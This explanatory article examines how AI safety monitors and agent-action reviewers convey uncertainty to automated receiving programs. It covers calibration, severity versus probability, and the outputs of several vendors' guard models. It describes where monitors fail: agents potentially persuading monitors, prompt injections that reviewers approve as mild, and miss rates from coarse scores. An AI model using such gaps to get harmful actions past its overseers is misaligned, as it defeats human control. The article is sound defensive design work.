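# How AI Safety Monitors Should Express Uncertainty to Automated Systems

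## Monitors, receiving programs and the terms of probability

An AI safety monitor is a model or program that judges whether an AI system's input, output or action is harmful. Many monitors are guard models, which are classifiers, now usually built on language models, that screen prompts and responses against a safety policy. A guard model usually takes in a user's prompt or an assistant's response, labels it safe or unsafe, and adds a category of harm if the label is unsafe (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*). Other monitors watch agents (AI systems that run commands and change files) and judge each action before it takes effect.

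A person with a queue of alerts may then act on the monitor's judgment. Often a receiving program does so instead, meaning software that reads the monitor's output and allows, checks or blocks the case without a person. Designers have to decide what the monitor should send to that program and how it should express doubt, and some mathematics can inform those decisions.

### One command, from proposal to verdict

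Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such link from end to end. Suppose a user asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote ones on a server that colleagues may share. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them.

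The program first compares the command with fixed rules, which let the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project without the monitor's approval. The rules don't give the same permission for deleting remote branches, so the program sends the command to the monitor, together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve the command.

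The monitor is a language model, and its fast filter produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "no", the command runs. If it is "yes", the program gives the model the same material again and lets it reason in writing, and the answer to this reasoning check is final. In this case the reasoning check should block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and calls in a person. If no one is available, it ends the process.

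For most commands it receives, the monitor sends only one word, and that word has an effect only because someone decided in advance what the receiving program does next.

### Why the reader matters

A person who reads "probably unsafe" can ask what it means. Before deciding, she can open the command, find that the branches have a backup, and remember that the same monitor flagged something trivial an hour ago. The receiving program only applies a rule of the form "if the output is X, do Y", the same way every time. If whoever wrote the rule took "probably" to mean 90%, and the monitor uses the word at 55%, the program repeats the error until somebody notices. The program also needs a fixed meaning for a missing answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar reviewer in the coding agent Codex, says that the program reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent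 that a timeout alone doesn't prove danger.

This is a weak argument for returning the decision to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where the organisers had swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain. So the program stays in the loop, and somebody has to decide beforehand what its input means.

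### The terms

A *score* is any number that a monitor attaches to a case. In *HARDE* (2026), a study of risk detection and control for running agents, the monitor returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 0 (clearly appropriate) to 100 (clearly concerning or deceptive). An action scored 70 is more suspicious than one scored 40, but this does not necessarily mean that 70 of every 100 actions with that score are harmful. Higher scores also do not always indicate more danger. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives the probability that a text is *safe* and raises an alarm when that number falls below a limit. A program that treated high numbers as a sign of danger would mistake safe for unsafe, or the reverse, in most of that monitor's cases.

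A *calibrated probability* is a score that matches frequency, so about 10% of the cases given 10% are harmful. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: on the days when the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Calibration describes a group of days, so another forecaster who groups the days differently can announce 30% for one of those days and also be calibrated. Likewise, two calibrated monitors can give the same command 10% and 30% without either being wrong.

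*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the case is harmful, which is separate from the probability that it is harmful. Anthropic graded past sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. The database case could deserve more attention than the scratch file even if the monitor assigns it a much lower probability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of agents' internal states before they use a tool, would map a reading such as "risk: HIGH" to sandboxing, blocking or a request for approval. That reading could refer to either severity or probability unless the designer specifies which.

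The *base rate* is the share of all screened cases that are harmful. If 10 of 10,000 screened commands are harmful, it is 0.1%. The exact base rate for live agents is unknown, but it seems to be low. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Those denials were about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Denials are only a rough guide to harm, since some are mistakes and some harmful actions get through. Still, the two percentages show that a base rate means little unless its denominator is stated.

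Three measures describe how often a monitor errs. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through an example of 1,000 cases that is easily adapted to monitors. In the adapted version, 100 cases are harmful and 900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 80 of the harmful cases and 90 of the harmless ones.

- The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
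- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 80 of 170, or 47%.

Fewer than half of the flags here are right, although someone who hears "a false alarm rate of 10%" may conclude that nine in ten are. Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the monitor's false alarm rate and miss rate stay the same.

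A *threshold* is the value at which the receiving program changes its action, for example from allowing a command to blocking it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 without changing the scores cut the miss rate from 18% to 5% and raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 19%.

Claude Code shows the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses, because a second check of flagged actions has the same effect as moving the threshold. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 8.5% for the fast filter alone and 0.4% after the reasoning check reviewed the flags. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a loose estimate because there were so few cases (the 95% interval runs from roughly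 9% to 30%), but Anthropic does not downplay it.

### A good ranking is not yet a probability

A monitor's scores can rank cases correctly and still be wrong as probabilities. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives a small example that can be adapted to a monitor that outputs only 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose that 20% of the cases scored 0.4 are harmful, and 80% of those scored 0.6. A program that blocks cases scored above 0.5 works as intended, but one that blocks only above 0.7 never blocks anything, even though 80% of the cases scored 0.6 are harmful.

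Baygin and colleagues use 5,000 simulated cases to show that good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Each case has a number *z*, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*az*)) converts to a stated probability. They set *a* to 0.5, 1 and 2, and drew the outcomes so that *a* = 1 gives the true probabilities. A case with *z* = 2 is therefore assigned 73%, 88% or 98%, and only 88% is correct. Multiplying every *z* by the same positive constant doesn't change the order of the cases, so all three versions rank equally well. In each, a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one 82.5% of the time, a standard measure of ranking called the AUROC. The three versions also give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.5. But their expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is about 1 percentage point for the true version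 and about 10 for each of the others.

Real guard models can also rank cases well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model with a dozen others. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe cases best on average, but its calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for theirs. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that nine guard models were generally overconfident, and that several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct still ranked well on datasets new to them, but even the best calibrated missed the observed accuracy by about 20 points. A builder therefore can't judge a model's probabilities from documentation that reports only an AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*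 (2026) uses AUROC precisely because the confidence that models report about themselves is often on the wrong scale.

A score on the wrong scale causes practical problems when a program uses it to decide which cases need a second look. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that decides alone when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. With calibration training, the model handled roughly three-quarters of the test cases by itself, close to what its designers had intended. Without that training, it handled about two-fifths by itself, and although it was accurate on those, they were the easy cases.

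Calibration allows forecasting and decision-making to be done separately. Gopalan and Hu prove that a decision-maker who has only a calibrated prediction does best, on average, by treating it as the true probability. This holds whatever actions are available and however their outcomes are valued, and only calibrated predictions have this property in every such case. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes the same separation using two teams, one that makes forecasts and one that optimises decisions. As long as the forecasts are calibrated, the decision team, which corresponds to the receiving program here, does not need to know how the forecasting team made them.

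A monitor that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one command from another. Calibration also holds only on average over all the cases that share a score, so a monitor can be calibrated over all commands together and still be poorly calibrated for a particular kind, such as database commands.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that the right form of message depends on the receiving program's aim. A program designed for the best average result needs the probability. A program designed for a result it can count on in, say, 95% of cases can do equally well with a suitably chosen set of possibilities that contains the truth 95% of the time, provided it then prepares for the worst possibility in the set. When there are only two possibilities, the monitor can send the set as one word, "harmless", "harmful"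 or "either".

### A running example

An invented case makes these choices concrete. A coding agent proposes commands, a monitor judges each one, and a receiving program allows it, sends it to a second check or blocks it. The costs are in arbitrary units:

| What the program does | Cost if the command is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 100 | 0 |
| Send to a second check | 1 | 1 |
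| Block | 0 | 5 |

The example assumes that the second check is always right, so its only downside is the 1 unit of time and computing it uses. Real checks make mistakes, as the extra misses from Claude Code's reasoning check show, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. Harmful commands make up 10% of the builder's labelled test set but 0.1% of live traffic, which is 1,000 versus 10 in every 10,000 commands.

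The monitor could send this program a verdict ("allow" or "block"), a confidence level chosen from a few ordered labels such as low, medium and high, or a number. Which should it send, and what must be true of the message before a program can safely act on it?

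## What deployed monitors send to other programs

Many builders call a monitor run by Google, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI, and that company has already chosen which fields the monitor returns and what they are called. Builders first have to find out what each field means, because the names are a poor guide. All four companies use the labels "low", "medium" and "high" somewhere, but depending on the product, those labels stand for a probability, a severity, or a mixture of things called "risk".

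### Google

Google offers its Gemini models through two interfaces that treat harm differently. The simpler one, the Gemini API, has adjustable filters for five categories, including harassment and prompts designed to get around safety measures. Google's *Safety settings* lists four levels of probability that content is unsafe (negligible, low, medium and high), and the developer picks the lowest level to block in each category. The filters do not measure severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second sentence worse.

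The developer's program never receives the probability level. When a filter blocks something, the call fails with an error code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" and a request to change the input. But a person using AI Studio, Google's web page for trying out the models, can hover over the notice to see both the category and the probability. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a response without an error may never have gone through one.

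The cloud version sends much more. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a probability score and a severity score for each category. Both run from 0 to 1 and are divided into the same four levels. In a sample reply for a blocked answer, the dangerous-content rating has a probability of 0.954 (high) and a severity of 0.434 (medium). This is the only one of the large companies' interfaces described here that reports both scores for the same content. Google Cloud does not state how often content with a given score turns out to be harmful, so a builder shouldn't treat 0.954 as a calibrated probability without checking it.

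Google Cloud states that it rounds both scores to one decimal place, but its sample replies show seven or more decimal places. In those samples, a severity score of 0.285 is labeled "low" and one of 0.308 is labeled "medium". Both round to 0.3, so a program that received only the rounded score couldn't work out the level. Logging the score and the label together is safer.

The blocking rule depends on where the developer sets it. Through the cloud API, the default method blocks content if either the probability score or the severity score reaches the chosen level. In the cloud console, the web page for the same settings, the filter uses only the probability score. An answer with a low probability and a high severity is therefore blocked at "block only high" through the API but allowed at the equivalent setting, "block few", in the console. The default method can also block content that is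 very probably fine. One sample rating for hate speech has a negligible probability, 0.11, and a low severity. At the strictest setting, the severity score alone would be enough to block the content.

A builder who wants to apply a different rule needs the scores without the blocking. Google Cloud has a setting for this, but not every customer can use it, and switching the filter off also removes the scores. The filters have no version numbers of their own. Google Cloud leaves them unchanged for a model it has already released but may change them for the next one, so a builder who switches models needs to test the threshold again.

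### Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers safety filters through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters give each prompt and response a confidence level of none, low, medium or high in each of six categories. AWS explains that "high" for hate means a high likelihood that the statement is hateful. These labels express uncertainty, but they don't include figures and they lose some information.

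The developer then sets a filter *strength*, which uses the same four words in the opposite direction. A low-strength filter blocks only high-confidence content, and a high-strength filter blocks everything from low confidence up. A developer who sets the strength to "high" expecting it to block only high-confidence content gets the strictest filter instead. The developer can also set the filter to report what it detects without blocking it, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, the reference page for these settings. This is useful during a trial, when the developer wants to see what the levels mean on real traffic before the filter blocks anything.

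Another Bedrock interface instead returns a number, which AWS's *Score definitions* calls a "severity score". It has six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS is unusually explicit that the score describes the content and not the model's confidence. The score measures how strongly the content matches the definition of a category or an attack, which isn't quite severity in the usual sense. A program would therefore also be wrong to read it as an estimate of the damage. For example, a textbook attempt to bypass a model's rules to get a rude limerick could score 1.0, while a vague request for something far more dangerous could score 0.4.

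For personal data, such as names and addresses, the same interface returns a confidence score, which does indicate how certain the model is that the data are present. So a 0.8 from the hate filter does not mean the same thing as a 0.8 from the personal-data filter.

### Microsoft

Microsoft grades the severity of content as safe, low, medium or high in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). It defines each level and gives examples. Under violence, telling someone "You are the bomb!" is safe, a defence of physical punishment is low, and a bomb threat against a hospital is high. No other scale discussed here is documented as fully, and a builder can compare any label with its definition. But the output has no field for uncertainty, so the program receives a single level even when the classifier finds a sentence borderline.

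"Low" from Microsoft can mean that the content is certainly an insult, though a mild one, while "low" from Amazon's content filter means that the content is probably not harmful. A program written for one service and moved to the other could run without errors and still misread most of the labels it received.

Microsoft's table of thresholds appears to swap the descriptions of two settings. It calls "low", which flags everything of low severity and above, the least restrictive setting, and "high", which flags only the most severe content, the most restrictive. A setting that flags more content restricts more, so a developer who chose "high" for maximum protection would get the weakest filter short of none. Sending one mildly offensive test message at each setting would show which is stricter.

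### OpenAI's misalignment alerts

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts from a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when, for example, it moves sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying it, so an action may be complete before the alert arrives. The customer's program first receives only an identification number, which it uses to fetch the alert. The alert contains a category, a reason, a flag for whether the system paused the request, and references to the affected work. The reason is either empty or only a description of the category.

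None of these fields gives a probability or a severity. OpenAI expresses the uncertainty once for all alerts, in its documentation, where it explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review but does not establish that the agent disobeyed. If the pause flag is true, the system has registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped, and the block does not undo its earlier actions.

Because all alerts within a category look the same, a receiving program can't send the doubtful ones to a lightweight second check and reserve the full shutdown for the clear ones. It can still stop sending actions for that conversation, keep the records and notify a person, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends when the monitor stops a request.

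Set side by side, the interfaces differ mostly in whether they report doubt at all:

| Interface | What the program receives | Does a field carry uncertainty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini API | An error code after a block | No |
| Google Cloud | Probability and severity, each as a score and a level | Yes |
| Bedrock content filters | A confidence level from none to high | Yes, in four steps |
| Bedrock severity score | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | No |
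| Bedrock personal-data check | A confidence score | Yes |
| Microsoft | A severity level from safe to high | No |
| OpenAI's alerts | A category, a reason and a pause flag | No |

### How the Codex reviewer lost its score

The reviewer that approves or denies commands in OpenAI's coding agent Codex used to output a number. It first appeared, under the name Guardian, in pull request 13692 (a proposed change to Codex's public code), *Add guardian approval MVP*. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a profile of an engineer's contributions, dates the change to 7 March 2026.

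That version of the reviewer had to answer in a fixed format with a risk level (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. The program approved an action only if the score was below 80. It didn't use the risk level, so an answer of "high" with a score of 70 would have passed. If a review failed or timed out, the program recorded a score of 100. This kept the action from running, but it would also have grouped lost connections with the most dangerous commands in any later statistics.

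The meaning of a score of 80 is unclear. A comment in the code equates scores below 80 with low and medium risk, and the answer format requires a number without tying it to any frequency. A builder therefore had no grounds for reading the threshold as an 80% chance of harm.

Six days later, pull request 13860, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* (charley-oai, 2026), made the result of each review available to other programs that display or manage Codex sessions. The message had a status, such as approved or denied, and optional fields for the score, level and rationale. The pull request marked the format as unstable and likely to change soon.

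By April the output no longer included the score. Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* lists a status, a risk level with a new top value of "critical", a rationale, and a new field for how far the user had authorised the action. Vaughan, who writes about Codex independently, connects the structured rationale with pull request 17061. In one of Vaughan's sample messages, the reviewer denies a command that would give administrator rights to an account, with a risk level of "high" and an authorisation of "low". A value of "high" counts against a command in the risk field but in its favour in the authorisation field.

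The decision rule also changed. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action goes ahead only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. The reviewer always denies critical actions.

OpenAI has not said why it removed the numerical score, so the change is not necessarily a judgment against such scores. When Trębacz and colleagues described the reviewer at the end of April, they said it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, but they did not discuss the score or its removal. The newer format has one clear advantage over the single score, which combined how dangerous an action was with whether the user had asked for it. Someone reading a denial can now see which of the two counted against the action.

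Neither format separates probability from severity, and there is some evidence that severity strongly affects the reviewer's decisions. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic prompt injections, which try to hijack an agent through instructions planted in material it reads. The reviewer denied 99.3% of the attacks that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. It approved most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. All of these cases were attacks by design, so many of the approvals indicated only that the harm was mild, not that an attack was unlikely.

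That matters because programs other than the one that runs the command sometimes read the reviewer's decision too. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI agent that helps the company's security team investigate alerts and looks up the reviewer's approval decisions in the Codex logs. If an agent like that took an approval as evidence that no attack had happened, it would be wrong in these cases.

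Codex gives builders a decision and an explanation, and OpenAI's documentation describes nothing more precise. In August 2026, Vaughan still found no confidence score that a builder could calibrate (*RADAR at Meta*, 2026). OpenAI was still changing the reviewer in November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Builders who rely on an optional field should probably pin their Codex version and recheck the format before each upgrade.

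### When a program reads severity as probability

The running example can show how much is lost by confusing the two. Suppose the coding agent proposes a hundred database migrations, which are scripts that change how a database is organised, and a hundred clean-up commands, which delete temporary build files. Two of the migrations would wipe production data, a loss of 5,000 units each. For 90 of the clean-up commands, somebody still needs the files and has to spend a few minutes making them again, a loss of 4 units each time. As before, a second check is always right and loses 1 unit, and blocking a harmless command loses 5.

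The monitor accurately reports severity as 0.8 for the migrations and 0.2 for the clean-ups. The builder mistakes these scores for probabilities of harm and sets the receiving program to block any command that scores above 0.5, meaning to stop those that are more likely to be harmful than not. The program therefore blocks all hundred migrations, although only 2 are harmful, and allows all hundred clean-ups, although 90 are harmful.

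| What the program acts on | Migrations | Clean-ups | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity, read as a probability | Blocks: 490 | Allows: 360 | 850 |
| The true probability alone | Allows: 10,000 | Blocks: 50 | 10,050 |
| Either number at 0.5 or above | Blocks: 490 | Blocks: 50 | 540 |
| Probability and cost together | Second check: 100 | Blocks: 50 | 150 |

In the second row, the builder has noticed the mistake and replaced the severity score with a perfectly calibrated probability, but kept the threshold. The result is much worse. The program receives a 2% probability of harm, allows every migration and loses the data twice. The figures are invented, but the correct probability does worse than the misread severity whenever the loss from a wiped database exceeds 400 units. Google points out the same gap in the Gemini API's filters, which block on probability alone.

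Google Cloud's default method resembles the one in the third row. It stops both kinds of harm, but it also blocks 98 harmless migrations, because a rule triggered by either number can't account for a grave harm being improbable. The program in the last row multiplies the two numbers. Allowing one migration leads to an average loss of 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 units, compared with 4.9 for blocking it and 1 for checking it. For a clean-up, the average loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units for allowing it, 0.5 for blocking it and 1 for checking it.

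The receiving program needs both the probability of the harm and its severity, but the monitor may not have to send both. If the program can recognise a production migration by itself and look up how much damage a failure would do, the monitor only needs to send the probability. The program has no similar way to get the probability from a severity score.

Software meant to make monitors easier to use can introduce the confusion. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that runs many different guardrails and, according to its page *Types*, returns every result in the same format, so that a developer can replace one guardrail with another without changing the application. The format includes a field called "score". If the old guardrail put a probability in that field and the new one puts a severity there, the application will keep running, but a threshold of 0.5 will mean something else. Other guardrails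 produce little that could go in the field. For example, the library instructs *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guard model that judges text against a policy the developer has written, to end its reply with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

If the documentation doesn't make clear what a score means, a builder can get a first idea by running the monitor on two groups of test messages. One group should contain obvious but mild harm, such as plain insults. The other should contain messages that are probably innocent but would be grave if they weren't, such as ambiguous remarks about a weapon at a school. A score that tracks probability should be higher for the insults, and one that tracks severity should be higher for the remarks about weapons.

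## Getting a score out of the monitor

A monitor that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can often be made to give a graded score. A builder can read the probabilities the model assigned to the two words, run the model several times and count the answers, ask it how confident it is, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods differ a lot in the resources and model access they need.

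Several methods of getting a score from a monitor produce a confidence in the *verdict* rather than a probability of harm. An "unsafe" verdict with 90% confidence implies a 90% probability of harm, while a "safe" verdict with 90% confidence implies a 10% probability. A program that reads the confidence and ignores the verdict will treat the most clearly harmless commands as the most dangerous.

### Token probabilities

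A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. At the point where a guard model gives its verdict, most of the probability usually goes to "safe" and "unsafe", and a little goes to everything else. Liu and colleagues discard everything else and renormalize over the two words:

P(unsafe) = e^(*z*_unsafe) / (e^(*z*_unsafe) + e^(*z*_safe))

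Here *z* is a token's logit, the raw number the model computes for it before converting the logits to probabilities. Many interfaces return the log probability instead. The formula gives the same result with either, because the two differ by a constant that cancels.

Suppose the monitor in the running example returns a log probability of −1.31 for "unsafe" and −0.46 for "safe". Those are probabilities of 27% and 63%, with 10% left over for other tokens. The score is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30. If the monitor returned only a verdict, this command would be labeled "safe", the same as a command scored 0.001.

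Some of the leftover 10% may be on other spellings of the same words. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which reads confidence from the words "True" and "False", adds the probabilities of variants with a leading space or capital letters. If a capitalized "Unsafe" accounted for 6 of the 10 points here, the score would rise to 0.33 / 0.96 = 0.34. It also helps to log the two words' combined probability, because if it is small, the model was about to write something else, perhaps a refusal, and the ratio means little.

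Getting a score takes almost no compute if the interface exposes token probabilities. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) supply the start of the model's answer, up to the label, and read the probabilities of the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Token scores tend to be overconfident, and they can depend on prompt details unrelated to harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open-weight models as content moderators on about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks. The prompt offered "flag" as option A and "do not flag" as option B. Hu then swapped the letters for four of the models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the model switched from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harm, or the reverse. OLMo-2-7B's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% on a benchmark of moral judgments.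 The verdict is whichever letter has the higher token probability, so the scores must have changed too.

Written reasoning before the verdict causes a different problem. Chegini and colleagues found that it pushes token scores toward 0 and 1, even for wrong answers. As the model reasoned about one harmless prompt, the probability it assigned to "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning improved the overall accuracy of a version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification. But with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, the model caught 13.8% of the harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without it. A monitor built like Claude Code's, with a one-token filter followed by a reasoning check, may therefore get its more useful score from the filter. Another option is to average the two scores, which worked well when Chegini and colleagues tested it on detecting unsupported answers.

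### Repeated runs

A builder who can't see token probabilities can run the monitor ten times with random sampling switched on and use the share of runs that return "unsafe" as the score. This works with almost any language model and costs about ten times as much as a single run.

Ten runs can produce only eleven scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so they can't give a score between 0% and 10%. In the running example, a command with even a 2% chance of harm should get a second check, because allowing it loses 2 units on average and checking it loses 1.

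A bigger worry is that agreement only measures how much the model's answers vary, and a model can make the same mistake every time. If it misreads a deletion command as safe in all ten runs, the score is a confident but wrong 0%. Hu had the six moderators answer each item five times. For five of them, agreement was the worst guide to which verdicts were wrong, and for the sixth it roughly tied with the model's written confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that ten runs made Llama models look overconfident and Qwen models underconfident, so a builder can't assume which way the error goes.

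### Stated confidence, and why it comes in so few values

The simplest method is to ask the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its verdict. Every provider's models can do this, and it takes only a few more tokens. But models tend to give the same few numbers repeatedly. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify the sentiment of film reviews and state its confidence. It used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%.

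The same researchers compared the cost and quality of several scores on four classification tasks, none of them about safety. The last column is the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a program drops the least confident ones, so higher is better:

| Score from Qwen3-32B | Cost relative to a bare verdict | Share of scores on the five most common values | Accuracy as doubtful answers are dropped |
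| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 1.0× | 0% | 0.723 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7× | 92% | 0.713 |
| Agreement over four runs | 4.0× | 100% | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence averaged over four runs | 6.8× | 45% | 0.734 |
| Stated confidence with weighted digits | 1.7× | 1% | 0.736 |

A monitor that only outputs 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 has five levels, even though its output looks like a percentage. Moving the threshold from 25 to 45 has no effect, but moving it from 45 to 55 changes the treatment of every command scored 50.

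Coarse scores cause avoidable losses even if somebody works out exactly how often commands at each level are harmful. Suppose the monitor in the running example prints 5 for 9,500 of 10,000 live commands. Of those, 9,400 have a 0.01% chance of harm and 100 have a 2% chance, but the program has to treat them all alike because they have the same score. Allowing them all loses 294 units on average, and checking them all loses 9,500. With a finer score that separated the 100 riskier commands, the program could check those for a loss of 100 units and allow the rest for an average loss of 94, a total of 194.

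Coarse scores are most harmful when a program can tolerate very few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on nine safety tests, using QwQ-32B without reasoning and allowing a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Token probabilities caught 30.6% of harmful texts on average, while stated confidence caught 10.0% and caught nothing on five of the tests. The two scores ranked the texts similarly overall, so the gap is probably due to the coarseness of stated confidence. If 3% of harmless texts get the highest number the model ever states, flagging that number already breaks the 1% limit, so the program can flag nothing. With reasoning, the averages were much closer, at 16.8% and 15.5%.

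The weighted digits in the table are a partial fix. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to other digits in each place, and Merdjanovska and colleagues average over them:

score = Σ 10*d* · P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* · P(units digit = *d*)

Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. Weighting each possible digit by its probability gives a score of 87 + 4 = 91. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct values instead of eight. With plain stated confidence, a program that needed 98% accuracy had to set aside 39.7% of the reviews, because the next looser threshold fell just short. With weighted digits, it set aside 28.1%. The method requires token probabilities, so it doesn't help builders who turned to stated confidence because they didn't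 have them.

### The dispute over stated confidence

One argument against stated confidence is that models use it badly. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, first released in 2025), Tian, Han and colleagues tested 14 models as judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Some models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, mostly stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time, and its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 39 points.

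GPT-4o's overconfidence on this test was not specific to stated confidence. Its error was also 45 points with token probabilities and 47 with agreement over ten runs. The more accurate judges had smaller confidence errors. Qwen3-235B, for example, was right 77% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 12 points.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that the usual advice to prefer token probabilities is out of date for recent proprietary models. Hsiao changed the prompt to warn the model that it had been consistently overconfident in the past, and to make it argue for "True", then for "False", before deciding, all in one call. One test used ten proprietary models and 2,700 examples from AggreFact, a collection of tasks in which the judge decides whether a source supports a claim.

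Calibration error fell for all ten models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hsiao reports a drop from 8.9% to 3.8% in one analysis and from 9.1% to 3.3% in another. Most of the improvement came from the warning, which alone lowered Sonnet 4.5's error from 9.1% to 4.2%. Having the model argue both sides mainly spread the scores over more of the scale. For GPT-5.4, adding this step to the warning raised the error from 7.1% to 9.1%. The full prompt also lowered the older models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average, while the newer models gained 0.7.

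The direct comparison with token probabilities is much narrower. It covers four GPT models and one dataset of news summaries, SummEval, which experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed with the experts' rankings better than token scores did on the more subjective criteria. Hsiao did not measure calibration in this comparison. Hsiao also used different prompts for the two methods, asking for a rating when using token scores and a true-or-false answer when using stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that such choices can change the result of a comparison, and requires both scores to describe the same answer to the same question.

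Stated confidence could plausibly carry information that token probabilities don't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a model's activations just after it had given an answer. These activations explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained, so the model wasn't just restating those probabilities.

Hsiao's tasks covered factual support and text quality, not harm, so a monitor's prompt would need a different warning. Hsiao's prompt warns the judge that it is especially overconfident when it answers "False". Replacing "False" with "unsafe" in that warning would nudge the monitor to let more through.

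On safety tasks, the evidence favors different scores for different purposes. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six moderators, but token probabilities were better for identifying likely mistakes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error was 0.086 with stated confidence and 0.195 with token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues also found that token scores performed better when false alarms had to be rare.

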